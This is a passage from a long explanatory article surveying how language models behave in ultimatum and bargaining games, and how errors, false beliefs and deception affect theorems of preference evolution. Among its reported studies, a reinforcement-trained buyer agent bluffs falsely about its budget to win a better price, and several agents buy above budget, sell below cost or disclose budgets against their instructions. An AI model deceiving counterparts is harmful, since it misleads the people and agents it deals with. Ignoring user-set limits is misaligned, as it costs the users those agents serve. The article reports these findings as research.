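The ordinary models gave about half even when nobody could punish them for keeping everything, so fear of rejection cannot be the whole reason for their generosity. The reasoning models gave less, but none came close to the selfish solution of giving nothing. DeepSeek-R1 gave about as much as the human average of 28%.

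### What models accept

Reasoning had no consistent effect on responders. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models accepted slightly smaller offers than their ordinary models did, though OpenAI's difference may be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 demanded more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also demanded more when it reasoned. The smallest offers the DeepSeek models accepted imply that α, the measure of envy, rose from about 0.13 to 0.39 with reasoning.

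These results qualify an earlier finding that stronger reasoning moves ultimatum play towards the theoretical solution. Teo cites this finding from a 2024 experiment by Kitadai and colleagues. Most models do accept lower offers than people do. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found this for GPT, Qwen and Llama models, but not for DeepSeek.

A responder could accept low offers out of selfishness or out of a habit of saying yes. To distinguish the two, the benchmark of 12 open models includes a second version of the game in which a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so a selfish one should reject any offer below 40. R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model and the only one of the 12 trained to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted higher ones. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting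 would have given it 40, which rules out a selfish calculation.

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5-7B made the opposite mistake in the ordinary game by rejecting nearly every offer. Envy can't explain these rejections, because the models turned down equal splits too.

Qwen3-32B is harder to classify. It had no cut-off in the ordinary game, but when rejecting gave it 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which were 7 and 3 points less than it would have got by rejecting. In the benchmark, this counts as a memorised human cut-off of about a third, but guilt could also produce it. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder with no envy and a guilt weight of 0.2 values rejecting at 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32, so it would accept 33 and reject 30.

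### Agents told to be greedy

Instructions only partly change this behaviour. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain over $10 for up to five rounds. The researchers ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. When both agents were told to be fair, they always reached a deal, almost always on the first offer.

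Greedy and selfless agents nearly always chose a strategy that fitted their role, such as "propose greedily", but the amounts fell short of what the researchers expected. They expected a greedy proposer to open by demanding at least 70% of the pot. They suggest that training on human preferences tempers extreme behaviour, though their experiment did not test this. A greedy proposer might also ask for less than 70% because it expects a larger demand to be rejected, which would be good play.

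The researchers treat accepting the first offer as the economically rational response. But waiting doesn't reduce the payoffs in their game, so a selfish responder can safely reject the first four offers and hope for a better one.

### Alternating offers and the cost of delay

In most real bargaining, the person who rejects an offer makes the next one. Ariel Rubinstein analysed this alternating-offer model in 1982, and *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ultimatum game as its one-round case.

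Suppose each round of delay makes a deal worth 10% less to both players, and let *x* be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The current proposer must therefore offer 0.9*x* and keeps 1 − 0.9*x*. Solving *x* = 1 − 0.9*x* gives *x* = 1/1.9, or about 53%, and the responder accepts at once. A less patient player gets a smaller share. If delay makes the deal worth 60% less to the buyer each round and 10% less to the seller, the buyer gets only 16% even when it proposes first.

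In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used a harder version in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. The prompts gave each side the profit formulas and the other side's level of patience. The first comparison paired each model with itself.

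The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of these negotiations, and the deals captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After accounting for delay, 66.2% of the surplus was left, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The strongest models made the most efficient deals but took the longest to reach them.

The prompts stated the cost of delay, so delay on this scale is a failure given the instructions. We can't always blame a particular agent, since rejecting a bad offer may be the best response to a partner who makes one. The agents did take some account of the cost, because bargaining lasted longer when the researchers removed it from the prompt.

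Some agents also signed contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such offers. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B), 0.6% of those between mid-tier models, and none of those between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3-Max agents.

The split of the surplus depended on the model's developer. When copies of a model bargained with each other, the buyer received on average 70% of the surplus for Qwen models, 50% for Gemini and 40% for OpenAI. General agreeableness cannot explain a 70–30 split between two copies, since the buyer should have given way as readily as the seller. The models seem to bargain differently as buyers than as sellers.

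Patience had the largest effect on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation explained by the experimental conditions. Liang and Xu point out that a user can choose the patience written into the prompt, regardless of how patient the user actually is. An agent that bargains as if it were more patient than its user may win a better deal, although the best setting varies by role and model. When it does, the user gains from the difference between the agent's subjective preferences and the user's material payoff, as the holder of a visible bias does in models of preference evolution.

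### Bargaining for a user

A model playing for itself may simply prefer equal splits. But if a user tells it to get the lowest price, being generous to the seller fails to serve the user's goal, even if it suits the model's disposition. Users may also have goals other than saving money. In a marketplace experiment that Anthropic ran with its employees, one participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", so an agent that conceded a few dollars for him served his goal. A user may also want an agent to refuse unfair offers on principle. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people consider such refusals no less appropriate when a model makes them on someone's behalf.

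Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave nine models explicit goals. Buyers had to get the lowest possible price within a budget, and sellers had to maximise profit without selling below the wholesale cost. The products were real cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The table shows how often some of the models broke their limits.

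| | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| **o4-mini** | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| **o3** | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.4% | 1.8% |

These are plain errors, because the prompts told the agents to reject such deals. Many occurred when the researchers set the buyer's budget below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. Agreeableness may have contributed, since the correct response was to end the conversation without a deal. Some weaker buyers instead kept haggling for all 30 rounds, even after the seller had named its final price.

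A noisy but sensible player should make fewer mistakes when the mistakes cost more. But *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that models broke their price limits about as often on expensive items as on cheap ones. The models may have judged losses as a percentage of the price, or they may have lost track of the limit without weighing the loss at all.

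Buyers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this gap may be mechanical, because a buyer with a small budget can complete a purchase only at a low price. But the researchers also saw buyers with large budgets accept the first price below their limit, despite instructions to get the lowest price. This behavior seems to reflect a readiness to agree more than an arithmetic error.

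### Opening prices, disclosed budgets and bluffs

Sellers can exploit that readiness. Some buyers with a budget 20% above the retail price paid more than retail. In conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer revealed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller then set its price near that figure. Setting that price is a best response for a seller who expects the buyer to accept, but accepting it is an error for the buyer, which knew the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

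Opening prices affect final prices even when they reveal no budget. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), sellers opened at either $550 or $520 for the same camera, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. Final prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Psychologists call this pull towards the first number anchoring. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost can reasonably take a high opening price as a sign that the cost is high, so anchoring isn't always a mistake.

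*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, as a buyer, sometimes offered a price and then made counteroffers below it. A seller has little reason to make concessions to a buyer who does this.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a negotiation in which a buyer bluffs successfully. The buyer had been trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It had $56 to spend, and the item had cost the seller $23.24. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer then offered $30, claiming it could go no higher. The seller noted that $30 was above its cost and accepted. The buyer kept $26 of the $32.76 surplus.

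If the seller believed the claim, accepting was its best response, because a profit of $6.76 is better than none. Insisting on $35 would have earned $11.76 if the buyer agreed and nothing if the sale fell through, so it was the better choice if the seller thought the buyer was more than 57% likely to agree. The claim should not have changed that estimate much, since a buyer who could afford more could make it just as easily. In its written reasoning before accepting, the seller compared the offer only with its own cost and did not consider whether the claim was true.

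### Strong agents against weak ones

Zhu and colleagues measured how much a user loses by having the weaker agent. They compared each pairing with a baseline of DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, using 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was 14.1% lower when GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, 7.6% lower when Qwen2.5-7B did, and 6.9% lower when Qwen2.5-14B did. Because the seller's costs stay the same, its profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. Weak buyers lost less, paying 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

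A model's general ability does not reliably predict its share of the surplus when it bargains with a model from another developer. Within OpenAI's family, Liang and Xu found that the stronger model had the expected advantage. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, swapping their roles as buyer and seller shifted the split by about 17 percentage points. Changing only the buyer mattered much less. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models they tested, kept only 27% when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A user who picked a selling agent by its general ability could therefore choose badly.

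Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied the same question with real goods. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. In two parallel versions, each participant was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

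For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices their users had set.

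The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. If users can't tell when their agent has bargained badly, they have little reason to replace it.

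## What happens to the theorems when players err

Models of preference evolution rely mainly on two results. If preferences are hidden, no type can earn more than players who care only about their own points. If preferences are visible, conditional cooperators can spread from any starting share. Both results assume that players have correct beliefs and play exact best responses. Language models often fail to meet one of these assumptions, so applying the results to them requires knowing which errors overturn the results.

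### Selfish players who never find out

The result for hidden preferences holds because a selfish player with correct beliefs already picks whatever earns the most points against the population. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, still assumed that players best respond to their beliefs, but allowed those beliefs to be wrong.

Her example is a centipede game with three stages. Player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can, then player 1 again. These are the points:

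| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops at once** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 2 stops** | 0 | 2 |
| **Player 1 stops at the third stage** | 3 | 1 |
| **Nobody stops** | 2 | 4 |

A selfish player 1 would stop at the third stage, because stopping gives 3 and continuing gives 2. A selfish player 2 who expects this stops at the second stage, and a selfish player 1 who expects that stops at the first. Altruists in this model maximise the two players' total payoff, which rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 6 as the game goes on, so they continue at every stage, whatever they believe.

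Everyone plays each role half the time. Players never learn their partner's type, and they see only the moves their partner makes. Selfish players start out thinking that others would probably act as they would. As player 1, they put the chance that player 2 will continue below 1/3. Continuing and then stopping at the third stage would earn them 3 points with that probability, or less than 1 point on average, so they stop at once. As player 2, they think player 1 will continue at the third stage with some probability *p* below 1/3. Continuing would earn them 1 + 3*p* on average, which is less than the 2 they get by stopping.

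Both choices are best responses to the player's beliefs, and neither produces evidence against those beliefs. A player 1 who stops immediately never sees what player 2 would have done. Only altruists get the game to the second stage, so player 1 would certainly have continued, but a player 2 who stops never discovers this. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, like the one in which a small reasoning model kept defecting against tit-for-tat.

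Let *q* be the share of altruists. Two altruists always reach the end and average 3 points over the two roles, while an altruist who meets a selfish player gets 0 in either role. Altruists therefore average 3*q*. A selfish player earns 1 as player 1. As player 2, it earns 2 from an altruist and nothing from another selfish player. Its average is (1 + 2*q*)/2, or 1/2 + *q*. Altruists do better when *q* is above 1/4. Gamba uses the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. For this game it becomes

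d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1/2)

Altruists die out if they start below one quarter and take over if they start above it, although nobody can see anyone's preferences.

In a population of altruists, a selfish newcomer with these beliefs averages 1.5 points, while the altruists average 3. With correct beliefs, the newcomer would earn 3 as player 1 and 4 as player 2, an average of 3.5. Selfishness therefore raises the newcomer's average by half a point, but the false beliefs lower it by 2. Selection removes the selfish preference because of the false beliefs that come with it.

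The result also depends on those beliefs. Gamba shows that selfish newcomers who think others will continue with probability at least 1/3 do better than altruists and spread until only about a third of the population is altruistic. Their belief about the third stage then stops being true, so behaviour has to change, but she leaves open how. She defends the pessimistic beliefs as natural for people who have no information and judge others by themselves. If players learned their partner's type after each game, they could work out the truth.

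### Beliefs that data cannot correct

Gamba's selfish players lack evidence. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies players who have plenty of evidence but interpret it with a model of the game that rules out the truth.

One example is a market with two firms choosing how much to produce. Suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus the total quantity. Two firms that understand the market each produce 4 units and earn 4 × 4 = 16. Now suppose one firm instead thinks each extra unit lowers the price by half as much as it really does. It adjusts its estimate of overall demand to fit the prices it sees, but never questions that assumption, and ends up producing 6 units. A rival that understands the market and recognises this type of firm cuts its output to 3. The profit per unit is then 3, and the mistaken firm earns 6 × 3 = 18.

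This is the commitment effect with a false belief in place of a bias, so it requires opponents who can tell which type they face. He and Libgober point out that it disappears when they cannot. Players who have a correct model and know how others behave are already doing as well as they can against the population they face, so no mistaken type can beat them. The theorem for hidden preferences therefore covers only selfish players with correct beliefs.

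Some false beliefs do badly when they are rare and well when they are common. In another of their games, two players each invest 1 or 2 units. These numbers for a player's own points satisfy their conditions:

| | Other invests 1 | Other invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player invests 1** | 2 | 3 |
| **Player invests 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing 1 is defection. The mistaken type overestimates how much the two investments add to each other, especially when its data come from low-investment matches. When the type is rare, it mostly meets well-informed players who invest 1. It then overestimates so much that it invests 2 even against them, and it earns 0.5 while they earn 3. When the type is common, its data come mostly from matches in which both players invested 2. Its overestimate is then smaller, so it invests 2 with its own type and 1 against the well-informed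 players. It now averages about 2.5 points, while the well-informed players average 2.

He and Libgober prove that if preferences are fixed, a type that does worse against every kind of opponent when it is rare cannot have the higher overall payoff when it is common. This need not hold for agents that learn, so the usual test of stability, which adds a few mutants and compares payoffs, is less informative about them. A type that fails the test might still persist if it started out in the majority.

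They also prove that learning can help mistaken types invade a population of well-informed players. In some sets of games, no type with a single fixed belief can invade, but a type that has a wrong model and adapts its belief to each game can. In problems with no opponent, neither type can invade.

### Noisy choice when preferences are hidden

Players with correct beliefs can also fail to act on them reliably. In a logit response, players make errors less often when those errors would lose them more utility. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) describes this as an important idea from behavioural economics. This pattern leaves the argument for hidden preferences incomplete, because how much utility an error loses depends on the player's preferences.

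As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the population cooperates 20% of the time in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and everyone knows this. Cooperating then earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and defecting earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

In this example, each player's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the precision λ is 5. For a player who values points, scaling divides the points by 5, so defecting is better by 1.2/5 = 0.24. This player defects with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.24)), or 77%, and averages 1.52 points. A second player cares only about defecting, so defecting has a utility of 1 and cooperating has a utility of 0. This player defects 99% of the time and averages 1.79 points.

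The player who wants points gets fewer of them. The table shows how this depends on precision.

| λ | Values points: defects | Values points: earns | Values defecting: defects | Values defecting: earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 1.20 | 50% | 1.20 |
| **1** | 56% | 1.27 | 73% | 1.48 |
| **5** | 77% | 1.52 | 99% | 1.79 |
| **10** | 92% | 1.70 | 100% | 1.80 |
| **20** | 99% | 1.79 | 100% | 1.80 |

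With no precision, preferences make no difference. With high precision, both players almost always defect, and the classical result returns. At intermediate precision, selection favours the distorted preference, which here is a taste for defection. Error favoured altruists in Gamba's game, so errors do not push evolution in one general direction.

The population's average payoff falls when players who value only defection take over. If everyone values points and λ is 5, the cooperation rate settles at about 23% and the average payoff is 1.63 points. This state is a quantal response equilibrium, meaning that each player's noisy choice is a response to everyone else's. After the takeover, the cooperation rate is below 1% and the average payoff is 1.02 points.

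The theorem is more accurate about behaviour than about preferences. Selection still moves play towards mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium when payoffs are measured in points, but it does so by replacing the players who value points.

Without the scaling of utilities, a player who valued every point ten times as much would choose as precisely as a player with a λ of 50, and would not need a taste for defection. Selection in the example rewards reliable choice, and a distorted preference is one way to get it. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, mention a related result by Frenkel, Heller and Teper, in which several hidden biases survive together because each roughly compensates for the errors the others cause.

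A preference for one action also helps only in some games. Suppose the same two players move to a stag hunt in which a shared stag gives each hunter 2 points and a hare is always worth 1. If 90% of the population hunts the stag, a player who values points hunts it 88% of the time at a λ of 5 and averages 1.70 points. A player who cares only about hunting the hare averages 1.01. The rigid preference gained 0.27 points in the prisoner's dilemma but loses 0.70 here, so if a population played both games equally often, selection would favour the player who values points.

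### Noisy reactions to visible preferences

When preferences are visible, the theorems assume that players react correctly to what they see. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) is a recent example in which players make no errors. Each agent gives a weight δ to the other player's points and 1 − δ to its own. All agents know each other's weights and always play a Nash equilibrium of the game that these weights define.

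Their model has no built-in reciprocators, but some weights produce them. If every outcome except mutual cooperation gives the standard points, an agent is a conditional cooperator when δ is between (5 − *R*)/5 and 1/5, where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation. Such weights exist only if *R* is above 4. In their simulations, with 5 points for a lone defector, cooperation evolved once *R* passed 4.

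In the standard game *R* is 3, and no weight of this kind produces a conditional cooperator. The next illustration therefore returns to the conditional cooperators who value mutual cooperation at 6. They intend to cooperate with each other and to defect against selfish players. They carry out the intended reply with probability *r* and do the opposite otherwise, either because they misread the other player's type or because they slip. Selfish players always defect. The average payoffs are:

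- Two conditional cooperators each get 3*r*² + 5*r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² = 1 + 3*r* − *r*².
- A conditional cooperator who meets a selfish player gets *r*, because it earns 1 when it defects as intended and 0 when it cooperates by mistake.
- A selfish player who meets a conditional cooperator gets *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*.
- Two selfish players get 1 each.

If conditional cooperators make up a share *s* of the population, they do better than selfish players when

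*s*(1 + 3*r* − *r*²) + (1 − *s*)*r* > *s*(5 − 4*r*) + (1 − *s*)

which rearranges, as long as *r* is above about 0.63, to

*s* > (1 − *r*)/(6*r* − *r*² − 3)

| Intended reply made | Share needed to grow |
|---|---|
| **100%** | Any |
| **90%** | 6% |
| **80%** | 17% |
| **70%** | 42% |
| **Below about 63%** | No share is enough |

With perfect reactions, a single pair of conditional cooperators can start to spread. With 90% reliability, they must first reach 6% of the population some other way, such as by chance or a tendency to meet each other. Once they are common, they still resist selfish newcomers, because they earn 2.89 points and the newcomers earn 1.4. Below 63% reliability, selfish newcomers do better even in a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators.

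Conditional cooperators need a minimum share mainly because they sometimes cooperate with selfish players by mistake. If they erred only with each other, any share would be enough, because they would still earn more than 1 point together and exactly 1 against everyone else. If they erred only against selfish players, they would need a share of 14% at 80% reliability, not much less than the 17% in the table. The most reciprocal models rarely make this mistake. Players who reacted to visible preferences as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to past moves in Affonso's games would need a share of only 2.5%, though reacting to a past move is easier than reacting to a preference.

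The earlier noise level is much more damaging. A conditional cooperator's utilities run from 0 to 6, and it prefers the intended reply by only 1, whether its partner is certain to cooperate or certain to defect. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a λ of 5, it makes that reply with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5/6)), or 70%. That puts the required share at about 42%. If conditional cooperators also allow for each other's errors, they have less reason to cooperate with a partner who does so only 70% of the time, and the rate of cooperation between them falls to 50%. The required share is then about 89%, even if selfish players still never err.

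Errors in players' signals about their opponents' preferences can matter as much as how often players receive those signals. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching, may stop being stable if players occasionally receive a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences, even if such signals are very rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often players receive it. A population that constantly receives vague signals about preferences therefore behaves much like one in which preferences are hidden.

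### Deceiving others about one's preferences

The errors so far have been accidental, but a player can also cause errors in others by pretending to have a preference it lacks. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each individual has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and it loses more points the higher that level is. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and chooses what the victim believes about the deceiver's next move. The victim then best-responds to that false belief. In all other matches, both players see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

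Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then depends on the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 points with the standard payoffs. Heller and Mohlin compare this gain with the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of a higher level divided by its probability of deceiving someone at the lowest level. (If there are several higher levels, they use the lowest such ratio.) Suppose the only higher level costs 0.6 points and succeeds 40% of the time. The effective cost is 1.5, and a deceiver among cooperators averages 3 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 3.2 points, more than a cooperator's 3, so deceivers spread. If deception succeeds only 25% of the time, the effective cost is 2.4, a deceiver averages 2.9 points, and cooperation is stable.

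When the ability to deceive reduces fitness too little for cooperation to be stable, no state is stable, including mutual defection. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle between one phase in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and another in which several levels of sophistication coexist and play is inefficient.

Half of the theorem for visible preferences still holds when players can deceive each other. In almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception always works on less sophisticated players and carries almost no fitness penalty. The other half is that some efficient outcomes are stable even though they are not Nash equilibria in points. This holds only if deception carries a large enough fitness penalty and players always see each other's preferences in matches without deception. If they sometimes fail to see them, the prisoner's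 dilemma has no stable state, however large the penalty, although conditional cooperators can sometimes keep out plain defectors.

Heller and Mohlin deliberately made deception very powerful. Deceivers can make victims expect an action that nobody in the population ever takes, and victims never learn to discount such claims. The seller that believed a buyer's bluff about its budget came close to being this kind of victim. A victim who treated each claim as uncertain evidence would be harder to exploit, and Heller and Mohlin expect their stable outcomes to remain stable when deception is weaker.

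### Learning rules instead of equilibrium

In the models above, play still reaches some kind of equilibrium before payoffs are calculated. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models the learning process itself. Two players meet in a long repeated game, each with a strategy made up of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. A learner regularly compares its strategy with a slightly altered version and switches if the altered one serves its objective better.

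A selfish learner tries to raise its own payoff. The alternative, called fairness-mediated team learning, has two objectives. A learner following this rule tends to look for changes that raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and for changes that reduce the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

In the main example, a cooperator gives up 1 point so that the other player gains 2. Two selfish learners starting from random strategies reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and in most of the others they ended up defecting. When one of the two was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating. The team learner begins to cooperate now and then because mutual defection gives both players equal but low payoffs. As it tries to prevent a gap between their payoffs, it learns to cooperate only under certain conditions, which make cooperation profitable for its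 selfish partner too.

The two learning rules then competed, with more successful rules becoming more common. The winner depended on how long players had to learn before selection acted. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because team learners had lost payoff by cooperating early and had not yet benefited from it. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. After about 60 steps, team learning won from almost any starting share, including one in a thousand.

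Team learning needs both of its objectives. Learners with only the total-payoff objective ended up cooperating with partners who exploited them, and those with only the fairness objective got equal but low payoffs. Team learning also failed to take over in games where selfish learners already do well. In the hero game, a relative of the battle of the sexes, two selfish learners usually settle on one player's preferred outcome. This is unequal, but the average payoff is as high as it can be, so selection does not favor a fairer rule.

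None of this required players to see each other's objectives. It is still consistent with the theorem for hidden preferences, because many patterns of play in a repeated game, including mutual cooperation, can be Nash equilibria in points. The learning rule determines which equilibrium a pair reaches, and pairs can reach better ones with a rule that includes social objectives.

Each learner also knows exactly what an altered strategy would earn against its partner's current one, so it never adopts a worse strategy by mistake. A language model would have to estimate this from a few noisy rounds, which would probably take more than 60 steps. The crossover point is specific to this game and search method, but short horizons favoured selfishness in every game tested.

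### Choice rules across many games

A player who meets many different games may lack a definite belief about its opponent in some of them. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, asked which general rules of choice do best in that situation. They generated thousands of random symmetric games with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 10, and had eight types of player play every game against each other. Each type had one of four preferences (own payoff, total payoff, own payoff minus the other's, or regret). For each preference, one type believed that the opponent was equally likely to choose either action, and a second type assigned no probabilities and chose the action with the best worst case.

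The regret of an action is how much less it earns than the best reply to what the opponent did. Suppose hunting the stag earns 10 if the other player joins in and 0 otherwise, while hunting the hare always earns 1. A player who maximizes their worst payoff hunts the hare. A player who minimizes their worst regret hunts the stag, because the largest possible regret is 1 from hunting the stag and 9 from hunting the hare.

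Among players without probabilities, minimising regret was the only evolutionarily stable preference. In a population of these regret minimisers, each averaged 6.63 points, while a player who judged actions by its own worst payoff averaged 6.46. When all eight types competed, three survived: the regret minimisers without probabilities and two types with a 50–50 belief, one maximising expected payoff and the other minimising expected regret. The last two always make the same choices, because once a player has definite probabilities, the action that maximises expected payoff also minimises expected regret.

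In games with two actions, a player who minimises its worst regret makes nearly the same choices as a payoff maximiser who expects its opponent to choose by coin toss, even though the two players want different things. If neither action dominates, the worst regret from one action is how much better the other would have done in the case that favours it. The regret minimiser therefore picks the action with the larger total payoff across the opponent's two actions, which is also the best response to a coin toss. The types that selection favours all behave like level-1 players, and the type that loses is the payoff maximiser who assumes the worst.

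If each player lacks a belief in only 1% of games, regret is again the only stable preference, but its advantage over the payoff preference is only about a thousandth of a point per game when both face regret types. None of the eight types predicts its opponent, and Galeazzi and Franke expect that players with more accurate beliefs would do better. Their result challenges the wording of one theorem more than its substance, because "players who maximise their own payoff" covers types that behave very differently when they have no idea what the other player will do.

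### Will learning restore equilibrium?

Defenders of the theorems can reply that errors are temporary. If learning is much faster than selection, as the models assume, players will reach an equilibrium before selection has much effect, and the theorems will still apply.

*Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) models players who learn strategies that suit their preferences while selection changes those preferences. Stable play in the model must still be efficient when preferences are visible and a Nash equilibrium in points when they are hidden.

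The reply works best for wrong beliefs about simple games. If two players move at the same time and see each other's moves afterwards, even a selfish player who starts out badly mistaken will learn how often others cooperate. Gamba accepts this, but her objection concerns games with several stages, in which players see what others did but not what they would have done if play had gone differently. Repeating the same behaviour gives players no new evidence about that.

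Deliberate experiments could correct selfish players' false beliefs, and in Gamba's game the expected loss from experimenting can be small. A selfish player 1 who thinks player 2 is 30% likely to continue expects 0.9 points from continuing and 1 from stopping, so the expected loss from one test is 0.1 points. In a population of altruists, the discovery is worth 2 points in every later game as player 1. At a belief of 5%, the expected loss rises to 0.85 points, and an impatient player might never try the test. Gamba adds that one surprising move may not change a player's mind, because the player could attribute it to a slip or to the other player's own experiment. Her equilibrium is therefore most convincing for players who are very pessimistic, impatient or slow to update. Accidental errors would also weaken it, because a selfish player who sometimes continued by mistake would keep seeing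 altruists continue, which could correct the false beliefs that exact best responses preserve.

Learning does not help the mistaken players that He and Libgober describe. They already have enough data and fit it as well as their model allows, so more data would make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

Accurate beliefs do not remove noisy choice. Everyone in the illustration with hidden preferences already knew that the population cooperated 20% of the time, and the player who valued points still scored 0.27 points less than its rival. Experience would have to make choices more precise, as well as beliefs more accurate. Raising λ, the precision of choice, from 5 to 20 would shrink the difference to 0.01. A language model with fixed weights and a persistent preference for one action label would not become more precise just by playing more rounds.

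Learning speed is a separate problem. In experiments by McAvoy and colleagues, selection favoured opposite rules after 20 and after 60 learning steps, so whether learning counts as "faster than selection" depends on the game. *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 1998) shows that the required speed can also change suddenly. In its model, each player has a personal bias towards one of two actions and sees only how the population as a whole behaves. Players adjust instantly, while selection slowly changes the distribution of biases.

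In games like hawk-dove, where an action becomes less attractive as more people choose it, behaviour changes smoothly as preferences evolve. If hawks do well and a taste for playing hawk spreads, some players who were nearly indifferent switch to dove, which slows the change. In coordination games like the stag hunt, nearly indifferent players speed the change up. As a taste for hunting stags spreads, stag hunting becomes more worthwhile, so more of them take it up, which makes it more worthwhile still. At some point the old equilibrium disappears, and a large part of the population has to change its behaviour at once, although preferences have barely moved. In Sandholm's model, players do this instantly. Players who needed many rounds to relearn would be out of equilibrium during those rounds, and selection would meanwhile favour whichever types happened to adapt first.

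## Selection among AI agents in models and tournaments

Suppose people send AI agents to make deals for them, and whatever produces good deals becomes more common. Success could spread the users' preferences, the dispositions that developers gave the agents, or the agents' behaviour. If users' preferences spread, theorists have to assume that users choose their agents well and that the agents carry out their wishes. If dispositions spread, theorists have to assume that agents act on them consistently. If behaviour spreads, no assumption about rationality is needed, because an agent's payoff already includes the effects of its mistakes.

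### An AI that can only cooperate

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model selection on users' preferences. Some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Before a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each person picks an AI agent. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can also defect. Both players see which AI the other picked before acting.

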